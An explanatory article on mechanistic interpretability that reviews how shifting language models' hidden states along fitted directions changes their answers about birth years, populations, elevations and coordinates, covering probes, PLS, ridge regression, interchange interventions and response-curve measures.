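# How a language model's answers change when its internal representations of years, ages, coordinates and counts are shifted by degrees

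## How a graded intervention works and what is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When asked for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year, Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly answers 1902. The network computes long lists of numbers as it processes the question, rather than looking the year up in a table. A researcher who has studied enough of these lists can recover a year close to 1902 from them.

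Researchers can also change a model's internal lists of numbers while it is running. They shift the lists slightly in the direction that seems to represent a later birth year, let the model finish its answer, then start again with a larger shift. This is a graded intervention, a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers measure how the answer changes with the size of the shift. If the rest of the network treats a birth year as a position on a scale, a slightly larger shift should give a slightly later year. The answer might instead stay the same over a range of shifts and then jump by decades, or it might never change.

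### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or pieces of numbers. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a step called the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation, which has 5,120 entries in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

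### Fitting a direction

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, sampled 1,000 well-known people and places for each of six properties, including birth year and population. They asked the model questions with known answers, such as "What is the population of Akhisar?" For each question they saved the number the model gave and the hidden state at the last token of the name, in one chosen layer. They used the model's answer as the label even when it was wrong, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

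The next step is to find a direction, a vector u with as many entries as a hidden state, along which the quantity appears to increase. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a regression that predicts the quantity as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) fits such probes to the names of places and events, with real coordinates and dates as targets. The paper uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise much of its training data.

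Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares (PLS). The hidden states form a matrix X, with one row per person or place, and the answers form a column Y. PLS finds the direction in X whose projections covary most strongly with Y, removes what that direction accounts for, and repeats until it has k components. The prediction is then Y ≈ XWCᵀ, where W turns each hidden state into k scores and C holds the weight of each score. The better-known principal component analysis ignores Y and finds the directions along which X varies most, and in practice some of those only separate one type of entity from another. Each PLS component is a candidate direction for editing, but the component that best predicts the answers is not always the most effective for steering them.

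### The edit and its size

With a direction in hand, the researcher picks a layer and a token, replaces the hidden state h with

h + αu

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α is the edit weight. At α = 0 nothing changes; positive values should raise the quantity and negative values lower it. Each new α means a fresh run on the same prompt, and the outputs plotted against α make the response curve. Heinzerling and Inui used 80 edit weights per direction and tested on 100 people or places that had played no part in the fit. They edited a window of five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens, because later layers can partly undo a change made at a single spot.

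A push of α = 1 has no standard size, because it depends on how u is built and scaled. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 long sequences of random numbers and took u to be the difference between the average hidden state for sequences centred on 700 and the average for sequences centred on 300. With this u, a push of α = 0.5 covers half the distance between the two averages. When they instead built u from probe weights and scaled it to length one, α lost this meaning. They warn that it is then unclear which values of α matter, since earlier work found that small ones can do almost nothing and large ones break the model's output. Heinzerling and Inui, who also lacked a principled rule, set the range of α so that the edits covered the spread that PLS had found in the training data. Slopes from different papers therefore cannot be compared as if α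 measured the same thing in each.

Adding multiples of a single vector also assumes that the quantity is represented along a straight line, but the average activations for successive values often lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, therefore compare two routes between the same end points h₀ and h₁. The straight-line edit sets the activation to (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁ and raises t from 0 to 1. The curve-following edit fits a smooth curve s through the averages, finds the positions a and b of the two end points along it, and sets the activation to s((1 − t)a + t·b). Halfway along, the straight route may produce an activation that no ordinary prompt would.

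### Why predicting a quantity does not show that the model uses it

A probe can succeed on information that the network does not use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers x, y and z, computes the internal values x + y, x + y + z, and z, and outputs the second of these. For the input (1, 2, 3), the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first internal value recovers x + y perfectly, but changing that value to 9, or to a million, leaves the output at 6.

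Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have separate directions for "is in France", "is in Peru" and so on, without representing latitude. A latitude probe could add up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the labels used to train the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by withholding whole countries from the training data. The probes did worse on those countries but still better than chance, which they count as weak evidence for a real spatial representation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes more generally that probes should only generate hypotheses, which other methods such as interventions should then confirm.

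An intervention can test whether a model uses a direction u in its hidden state, because it shifts the hidden state along u and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. If the answer changes, something in the later layers depends on that part of the hidden state. A null result is weaker evidence, since it could mean that the model doesn't use the direction, that the researcher edited the wrong layer, or that later layers compensated for the edit.

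### Interchange interventions

A long-standing concern about h + αu is that the model might never produce the edited vector on its own. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, partly avoids this problem by using activation values from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, copies part of an activation, and pastes it into the same place while the model processes a base prompt.

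*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, an activation is copied from the source prompt "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" into the base prompt "The maximum of 3 and 10 is". Without the intervention, the model completes the base prompt with 10. When the copied activation takes effect, the model answers 3, not 60. The copy therefore transferred the information that the first number is the larger one, but not the value 60. A probe on the same activation could have found either piece of information without revealing which one the answer depended on.

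To score such cases, the researcher states in advance what each swap should do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the model's answer matches that prediction. IIA can be low even when a probe is perfectly accurate, as the small adding network shows. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first internal value carries x + y into the answer. Copying that value from the input (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should then give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but the network returns 6. The swap matches the prediction only when x + y happens to be the same for both inputs.

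Swaps can also be used to find the direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which rotates the hidden state into a new set of axes, swaps one or a few of the new coordinates between source and base, rotates back, and checks the answer. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. The resulting direction is chosen for its effect on the output, unlike a probe direction, which is chosen for how well it predicts a value from the hidden state. It can still overfit, so its IIA is most informative on prompts that the search never used.

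### Three ways to read the answer

The response curve depends on what the researcher records. Suppose a model splits its probability between two birth years, 1900 and 1950, and strengthening the edit shifts probability from one to the other.

| Edit weight α | Probability of 1900 | Probability of 1950 | Written answer | Mean of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1900 | 1905 |
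| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1900 | 1915 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1900 | 1922.5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1950 | 1930 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1950 | 1940 |

The written answer, here the more probable of the two candidates, stays the same for three rows and then jumps by fifty years. Heinzerling and Inui recorded this readout, the number the model writes. It is what a user would see, and it works for numbers of any length, including answers in words such as "7.5 billion". But it doesn't show what happens before one candidate overtakes another, so a jump in the written number doesn't prove that there was a jump inside the model.

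The probability of a single answer responds to the shift from the first step. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), for example, measures the change in the probability of a model's choice between two quantities. But a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so its curve must eventually flatten, whatever the earlier layers are doing, and an answer already at 99 per cent has almost no room to rise. A single probability also doesn't show how the rest is distributed. A fall in the probability of "1900" could mean that 1950 has become more likely or that the model has started to produce nonsense. To distinguish these cases, Wurgaft and colleagues record the probability of every candidate answer, plus a class called "other" for all remaining tokens.

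The mean of the predicted distribution is the sum of each candidate number times its probability. Any small transfer of probability changes it, so it can move smoothly while the written answer stays the same. It is the readout most sensitive to a gradual shift in a quantity, and probably the easiest to misread. In the table, the mean passes through 1922 and 1930, although the model gives those years no probability. Only the full distribution shows whether the model moves through the intermediate years or shifts probability from one fixed guess to another.

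The mean is also harder to obtain for some models than for others. Llama 3.2 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so Sarfati and colleagues could read a distribution over numbers from a single prediction. Qwen2.5 writes numbers digit by digit, so its next token gives only the leading digit. Hindupur and colleagues therefore used pairs of two-digit numbers whose first digits differ, which make up about 90 per cent of all two-digit pairs.

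### Monotonic is not the same as proportional

A monotonic response never moves in the wrong direction as the edit weight grows. A proportional response must meet the much stricter condition that equal steps in edit weight produce equal steps in output. The usual score, the Spearman correlation ρ, concerns only monotonicity. It ranks the edit weights and the outputs and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly reversed order to 1 for identical order.

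Suppose five equally spaced edit weights produce the outputs 10, 11, 1000, 1001 and 1002. The output rises with every increase in weight, so the rank correlation ρ is 1, the maximum. But a single step accounts for 989 of the total rise of 992. A straight line fitted to these points rises by about 297 per step, which is far from the size of any actual step. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks, is 0.87. Outputs of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 would also have a ρ of 1, but they would increase linearly with the weight.

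Flat stretches cause a different problem, because tied outputs share a rank, which lowers ρ. In the invented table, the written answer never moves the wrong way, but its ρ is only 0.87, while the probability of 1950 and the mean both have a ρ of 1 under the same edit. A reported ρ of 0.87 could therefore come from a clean step between two plateaus or from a noisy climb with a few reversals, and readers need the curve to tell which.

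### What a random push does

Any large enough change to a hidden state will disturb the output, even if its direction is unrelated to the quantity being studied. The random-direction control measures how much. Cacioli pushed activations along a fitted magnitude direction at four edit weights from 0.25 to 1.00, made the same kind of edit along ten random directions, and used the spread of those ten results as the baseline. Random directions work as a control because they hardly overlap with any given direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the fitted direction moves the answer no further than the random ones do, the experiment shows little more than that the model is sensitive to being pushed.

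Even if u outperforms random directions, it may represent large numbers in general rather than birth years. Heinzerling and Inui therefore checked for off-target effects by editing along the birth-year direction and asking the model for other quantities, such as the year of death. A change in the year of death takes some care to interpret, since a person born fifty years later ought to die later too.

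## Birth years, populations and elevations in Llama 2

Heinzerling and Inui posted their study online in March 2024 and shortened it for a computational linguistics conference that August. They tested four open models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Newer models have replaced these, so the results may not apply to current ones. The study's design is less dated, and several questions it raised are still open.

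### The definition of monotonic representation

The definition has two parts. Take a set of people with birth years q and hidden states x. A model represents birth year linearly if, for any two people i and j born in different years, the difference x_i − x_j equals αu, where u is a steering vector and α is a positive number. The second part adds order. For three people with q_h > q_i > q_j, write

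x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u.

The representation is monotonic if α_hj is greater than α_ij. This condition fixes the order of the values but not their spacing. Suppose the three people were born in 1850, 1900 and 1950, and the hidden state for 1900 lies 3 units of u away from the one for 1850. The hidden state for 1950 must then lie more than 3 units away, but the distance could be 3.1 or 300.

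Taken literally, this condition puts all the hidden states on a single straight line if one vector u serves for every pair. Two people born in different years then could not differ in anything else, such as nationality or profession, which is not true of any real model. Heinzerling and Inui instead test whether the model's answers come out in order as α grows, which should follow from the definition. Their evidence for a "monotonic representation" of birth year is therefore about the model's answers, not about where the hidden states for real people lie.

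Longitude, one of their six properties, does not meet the definition. It wraps around at 180 degrees, where moving east takes it from its largest value to its smallest. They kept it because it is locally monotonic almost everywhere.

### How well a few components predict the answers

The people and places came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Heinzerling and Inui kept only the top tenth by a combined ranking of Wikidata links and Wikipedia article length. The remaining questions are still varied, and include when Spock died (2263, according to Wikidata) and how high the Mahilioŭ Region is.

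They scored each PLS fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In Llama 2 13B, seven components predicted the model's birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91, and four were enough to reach 95 per cent of that score. When they shuffled the answers among the people, or replaced the hidden states with random vectors, PLS found nothing predictive. Death year, latitude, longitude and population all scored at least 0.79 in the same model. Elevation had the lowest score of the six properties in all four models, with 0.43 in Llama 2 13B, 0.41 in Mistral 7B, 0.37 in Llama 2 7B and 0.23 in Falcon 7B.

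Seven components are few compared with the 5,120 dimensions of the hidden states, or with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark used for similar data. But hidden states do not vary equally along all their dimensions. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates from other models that the states vary along only about 10 to 70 dimensions in practice. If Llama 2 is at the low end of that range, a ten-component subspace for latitude would include most of the dimensions along which its states vary.

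### Where the edits go

The place for the edits came from a small search on Llama 2 7B with the birth-year question. Editing only the last token of the person's name, between 0.2 and 0.4 of the way through the network, gave a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.99 between edit weight and answer. Editing it after the last layer gave 0.00, as the architecture predicts, because the name affects the answer only through attention steps that copy information to later tokens, and none remain after the last layer.

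They centred their five-layer window on a depth of 0.3, about the twelfth of the 40 layers in Llama 2 13B, and edited the tokens from two before the end of the name to one after it. They used this setting for every property and every model. They call their search for it cursory and expect that a more thorough one would find better places to edit. So a weak response from another property, such as longitude, may mean only that the setting chosen for birth years doesn't suit that property.

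### Karl Popper's birth year and the population of Zittau

The table shows answers from two examples. The first is a question to Llama 2 13B about Karl Popper's birth year, with edits along each of the top six PLS components in turn. The second is a question about the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, with edits along the top population component. The table includes about half of the paper's 21 edit weights and, for Popper, three of the six components.

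| Edit weight α | Popper, component 1 | Popper, component 5 | Popper, component 6 | Zittau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 | 1929 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1902 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1902 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
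| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 25,000 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 | 20,000 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 | 1906 | 20,000 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 | 1906 | 12,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 | 12,000 |
| ρ over all 21 weights | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Component 5 gives the tidiest response. The answer never moves the wrong way, and its ρ of 0.98 is the highest possible for a series with these plateaus, because tied answers always lower ρ. But the response is far from proportional. The largest positive edit moves Popper's birth year forward by 110 years, while the largest negative edit moves it back by only 22. Most of the backward shift comes in the first small step, from 1902 to 1882 at α = −0.1. The answer then stays at 1882 for five more steps before moving back another two years.

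This lopsidedness probably isn't unique to Popper. In the plot of the average change over 100 held-out people, the vertical axis runs up to 150 years and has no mark below zero, so the average answer cannot have fallen far. The same plot for Falcon 7B extends down to −150 years, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

Component 1 carries the strongest signal about birth year, but it is not the best one for steering. Despite a ρ of 0.91, the model's answer for Popper's birth year drops to 1619 at α = −0.4, stays there until −0.7, and then jumps forward to 1888 as α decreases further, even though lower α should make the year earlier. Component 6 steers even less well, since strong negative edits make the birth year slightly later. Heinzerling and Inui show this mismatch between predicting and steering only for Popper, and do not count how often it happens.

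Zittau's series has the same ρ as Popper's component 5 but a very different shape. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the model's answer for the town's population by 250, from 40,000 to 10 million. The next step multiplies it by 130, and from α = 0.5 onwards the answer is 7.5 billion. Negative edit weights over the same range only reduce it to 12,000. A logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the population by equal factors, would explain some of this, but not why the factor falls from 250 to 130 and eventually to 1.

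Heinzerling and Inui suggest two possible explanations, tokenization and the frequency of particular numerals in the training text, but test neither. The second is somewhat plausible, because 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the Earth. The model also switches from digits ("40,000") to words ("million", "billion") as the numbers grow, so the edit affects more than one token of the answer. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the activation space is apparently monotonic in this direction but not linear. The average curve for population suggests that Zittau is not an outlier, since the curve's axis runs to 4 billion people.

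### Average responses, and the puzzle of elevation

The overall result is the average of ρ over the 100 held-out people or places, with ρ computed separately for each. The table lists these averages for Llama 2 13B beside the R² of the PLS fits. The last column shows how well, on average, the same answers responded to the directions of eight other properties. These means are calculated from the paper's matrix of off-target effects.

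| Property | R² (components) | ρ, own direction | ρ, directions of other properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 (7) | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Death year | 0.84 (12) | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Latitude | 0.82 (10) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Longitude | 0.79 (17) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Population | 0.79 (5) | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Elevation | 0.43 (3) | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Heinzerling and Inui interpret the low values for longitude and population as a sign that the model encodes these properties less well. The last column shows this more clearly. They report no edits along random directions, so the off-target values are the closest thing to a baseline. By that comparison, the longitude direction is barely better at changing longitudes than a direction fitted to another property.

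Elevation is the hardest of the six to predict from the hidden states but the easiest to steer. This is partly because a high R² requires the hidden state to carry the particular value for each town, while a high steering ρ only requires that pushing further along the direction makes the written number larger. A model could have a good internal axis from low-lying to high up and still place most towns on it imprecisely.

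The questions may add to the vagueness, since "How high is Butte?" and "How high is Gozo?" have no single obvious answer, so the model may compute a number only in layers after the one whose hidden state the PLS model uses. Extreme values could also hurt the fit, because the elevations run from −213 to 8,849 metres and R² weights large errors heavily. But the populations run from zero to 4.9 billion and PLS predicted them much better, so extreme values can't be the only cause.

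The matrix is evidence that the elevation direction doesn't just mean "bigger number". The other eight directions move elevation with an average ρ of 0.55, well below the elevation direction's 0.88.

The high ρ is also weak evidence that the edited answers are sensible. The plot of elevation changes runs to about 6,000 metres, but nine of the ten places in the paper's printed random sample lie below 700 metres. The longitude axis runs to 14,000 degrees, although no longitude exceeds 180, so at least some of the edited answers were not coordinates.

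### Off-target effects and the idea of a shared "small to large" direction

Heinzerling and Inui ran their off-target check on every pair of properties. For this test they added three properties (area, the year an organisation or place began, and the year a person's career started), which gave a nine-by-nine matrix for each of the two Llama models. Each cell is the mean ρ over 100 people or places.

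They reported a mean on-target effect of 0.65 and a mean off-target effect of 0.53 for the 7B model, compared with 0.85 and 0.58 for the 13B model. To explain the difference, they suggested that different properties in the smaller model might share a subspace that encodes only "small" to "large", which later layers turn into a year or a number of inhabitants depending on the question. The larger model might have both this shared subspace and others specific to each property. They added that the idea needs more work.

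The contrast depends on a number that does not match the matrix. Both the long and the short version give 0.85 for the 13B model, but the nine on-target values that they print are 0.54, 0.84, 0.82, 0.88, 0.70, 0.76, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90, and these average 0.74. The other three means agree with the printed cells to within 0.01. With the corrected figure, the gap between on-target and off-target effects is 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.13 in the 7B model, which is not much of a difference to build a hypothesis on. (A smaller slip concerns the effect of the birth-year direction on death year. The text gives 0.68, which is the value in the matrix for the reverse case, and the right cell holds 0.66.)

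Other parts of the matrix mildly support the hypothesis. In the 7B model, five of the nine directions had a more orderly effect on some other property than on their own. In the 13B model, only three did (area, longitude and population).

These results are harder to interpret because the properties are related in the real world. When editing a birth year also shifts the death year, the shift may be a correct inference rather than a fault in the edit. Birth and death years also rise together in the training sample, so PLS cannot easily separate them, and a "birth-year" direction will partly encode death year. Heinzerling and Inui mention similar links between properties of places, for example that more people live in the northern hemisphere and that high places tend to have small populations.

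These links cannot explain every cell, because some pair an attribute of places with an attribute of people. In the 13B model, the population direction, which PLS fitted to places, shifted people's birth years with a ρ of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for population itself. In fifteen cells, a direction fitted to places (area, elevation, latitude, longitude or population) acts on a year in someone's life. The average ρ for these cells is 0.62 in the 13B model and 0.59 in the 7B model. This is the best evidence in the study for a shared "small to large" direction, and it is no weaker in the larger model.

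A random-direction control would have made the study stronger. Heinzerling and Inui describe each cell as the effect of a direction that PLS found for the targeted property, but they don't specify which of the several components they used. If they picked the most effective component in each case, some of the off-target ρ would result from that selection.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, gives another reason to be careful about comparing model sizes. In its main experiment, steering seemed to have a larger effect in larger models, but only in raw units, and the trend came from the measurement, according to the paper. The audit also found that some single neurons respond more strongly as a number grows, while others respond most to a particular range. Ranking the neurons by linear correlation picked out only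 the first kind. PLS also looks for linear relationships, so it would tend to return a monotonic direction even if the model also encoded numbers in other ways.

Heinzerling and Inui end the long version of their study by asking whether, if there is a shared direction, an edit that adds 100 years to a birth year would add 100 metres to an elevation, or something like 1,000 metres because elevations have a different typical range. Their data cannot answer this, because rank correlation ignores the size of a change and the matrix would look the same either way. They also suggest adding a penalty for side effects to the regression, which might show whether a more specific direction exists. Finally, they ask whether positions along a birth-year direction determine the model's answer when it must say who was born earlier. This question led to *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), a follow-up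 that they co-wrote.

### Later tests of the same result

Heinzerling and Inui limited their claims to English questions about common properties of well-known people and places, where the training data should help a model most. Later researchers have tested parts of the result, but most either did not edit the models' internal representations or used the same old models.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic, Inui and colleagues (2025) repeated the prediction half of the experiment on two newer models. They fitted PLS to hidden states at the question mark and measured how well the projections put people and places in the right order. For birth years, ρ was 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.03 in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. For populations, it was 0.63 and 0.62 respectively. The 0.84 matches the steering result for Llama 2 13B only by coincidence, since it measures order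 among unedited hidden states. They also argue that PLS can hide uneven spacing because it fits the projection to the true values. With principal component analysis, which does not use those values, larger numbers were closer together in several models.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested the editing itself more closely, again using Llama 2 7B and the birth-year data. The test used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", limited to people born from 1900 to 1999, so the next token is the decade digit. The readout was the expected decade, which is the mean of the predicted distribution over that digit. An interchange intervention replaced the position of one person's hidden state along the direction with another person's, rather than adding a chosen amount. If the model uses this direction, the expected decade should move to the second person's.

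Their main finding concerns how to fit the direction. For a given axis of the hidden states, the weight that a regression puts on it is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between position on the axis and birth year, σ² is the variance along the axis, n is the number of prompts and λ is the ridge penalty. With no penalty, the weight is cov/σ². Even an axis that has nothing to do with birth years will show a little covariance by chance, typically about σ/√n when the birth years have a standard deviation of one. Dividing that by σ² gives 1/(σ√n), which explodes as σ gets small. With 8,000 prompts, an irrelevant axis with σ = 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1, a thousand times the weight of an equally irrelevant axis with σ = 10. A penalty of 10,000 cuts the first weight to less than 0.0001 and hardly touches the second.

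In the experiment, the unpenalised regression predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the mean squared error against the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no edit. The best ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained on the swaps themselves, by distributed alignment search, reduced it to 6.4, and the ridge direction was within 26 degrees of that direction.

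A single direction in Llama 2 7B steers birth years, which confirms the core of the 2024 result with a different readout and a better-controlled edit. The steering is rather loose, and at best it reduced the root-mean-square gap to the intended decade from 3.7 decades to 2.5. Some of the remaining gap may come from the model's uncertainty about when people were born, which would keep the expected decade near the middle of the century.

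The formula also gives a possible reason why Popper's first component was not the best. As λ grows very large, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances alone, which is essentially how PLS chooses its first component. Emneby and colleagues found that steering improved as the penalty increased, up to a point, and then got worse. The first PLS component would correspond to too large a penalty, which avoids the explosion but steers less well than a moderate one.

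Heinzerling and Inui thought the caveat most likely to matter was that they edited along one direction at a time, although their own fits needed several components for every property. A single vector can only approximate a quantity whose hidden states form a curved shape in several dimensions. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted such shapes to Llama 2 7B's representations of time and space. Emneby and colleagues report that Modell also used them to steer the model's representations of years.

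## Latitude, longitude and historical dates

Longitude responded least reliably of the six properties that Heinzerling and Inui steered in Llama 2 13B, with an average ρ of 0.55. Yet longitude is easy to read from the Llama 2 models' hidden states. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered maps and timelines from these states with linear regressions, and much of the later work on places and dates tests whether models use that information when they answer.

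### Reading maps and timelines from Llama 2

For each of six sets of names, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted one ridge regression per layer. The table shows R² on held-out names at the layer 60 per cent of the way through the model.

| Names | Number | Target | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
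| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The regressions' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected New York to be difficult because most of its schools and churches are obscure. Small neural networks did hardly any better than the regressions on any of the six sets, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider strong evidence that the information lies along straight directions.

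The regressions lost much less accuracy when their training data left out a century than when it left out a country. Gurnee and Tegmark measured this with the proximity error, the share of names whose predictions land closer to the true spot than the prediction for the right name does. Chance gives 0.5. In the 7B model, leaving out a place's whole country raised the error for places worldwide from 0.071 to 0.170, while leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.129 to 0.133. Predictions for the missing countries landed in the right direction on the map but not in the right position, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the regression memorises the conversion from the model's own coordinates to degrees. If so, a shift that equals ten degrees north according to the regression may move the model's answer by a different amount.

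### Setting a single time neuron

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons, the units inside an MLP step, whose weights point in almost the same direction as the probe. The activation of one such neuron, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B, correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token is the decade digit. They fixed the time neuron's activation at one value on every token, repeated this over a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For comparison, they did the same with the first nine neurons of the layer. This graded intervention came several months before the one on Karl Popper's birth year. Setting the time neuron could change the predicted digit in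 all three cases they plotted, a song, a film and a book. But three titles are very few, and Gurnee and Tegmark give no measure of how far the answer moved or of whether it passed through the decades in order.

They set two space neurons to zero, one at a time, rather than sweeping them through a range of values, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these included "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the probability of the correct word, "Europe", fell to about a seventh of its former value. For the other, nearly all of the ten worst passages described climates. Oddly, when they zeroed time neuron 3610, only two of the ten worst passages involved the digits of a year. Most of the others were titles of songs and albums, perhaps because a date helps to narrow down which album a text is about. Zeroing a neuron shows that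 the model relies on it for some predictions, but a single edit cannot show whether the answer shifts gradually as the neuron's value changes.

### Moving cities towards and away from their true position

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the internal representation of a city's position in two small models. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, continues text as Llama does. DeBERTa-v2, with 1.5 billion, belongs to a family of models that supply word representations for other tasks. They trained probes to predict each city's coordinates from the hidden states, using cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in a public database. Neural-network probes clearly outperformed linear ones, unlike in Llama 2.

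Their edit does not add multiples of a fixed vector. It changes the hidden state h in small steps that reduce the probe's error:

h_{t+1} = h_t − ∂L/∂h_t

L measures how far the probe's predicted coordinates are from the true ones. Changing the minus sign to a plus pushes the prediction further from the true coordinates. Chen and colleagues varied the number of steps, which sets the strength of the edit.

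The first readout was a classifier trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last hidden layer. Its accuracy rose with every step towards the true coordinates and fell with steps away from them, while random noise made no difference. They also pushed Tokyo's hidden state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. This raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. However, the classifier was added to the model, and steps towards the true place put the correct location into the state it reads.

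For the second readout, they used GPT-Neo's prediction of the next word after the prompt "[city] is located in the country of", and edited its representation of the last token of the city's name at layer 12. After 80 steps towards the true place, the share of correct answers had risen by 0.0018, and the share of cases with the right country among the top five answers by 0.0035. After 80 steps away from it, both had fallen almost to zero. (The paper prints drops of 0.4959 and 0.6984 under labels that do not match its text. They probably belong to these two measures, which would put the unedited scores near 50 and 70 per cent.) The right country's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, rose by 0.0118 after the steps towards the true place and fell by 9.25 after the steps away.

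Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model was already close to its best performance, so that better spatial information could add little. A philosophical paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), quotes this explanation when it discusses the experiment. But the arithmetic of the edit would produce much of the imbalance anyway. Take a linear probe with squared error, and let the two columns of a matrix T hold its weights for latitude and longitude. If e is the probe's current error, one step changes it to

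(I − 2TᵀT)e towards the true place, or (I + 2TᵀT)e away from it.

The same number of steps towards and away from the true location can change the probe's estimate by very different amounts. If each step changes the error by 5 per cent and the probe starts 10 degrees off, 80 steps towards the true location reduce the error to less than 0.2 degrees, after which further steps have little effect. Eighty steps away increase it to nearly 500 degrees, which does not correspond to any position on Earth.

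The collapse is also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues report the random-noise control for the classifier but not for the next-word test. A large push in any direction might have had the same effect. Accuracy also doesn't show whether GPT-Neo's wrong answers were countries near the city's new location, because it only counts answers as right or wrong. The experiments do vary the strength of the push, and the effect has the expected sign, but the curves don't show how far the city moves.

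### Why coordinates are harder than birth years

Because longitude wraps around, squared error in degrees treats 179° east and 179° west as 358 degrees apart, although on the equator they are only about 220 kilometres from each other. It also ignores that a degree of longitude covers half as much ground at 60° north as at the equator. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the distance over the Earth's surface. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, and differences Δφ in latitude and Δλ in longitude, this is

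d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ),

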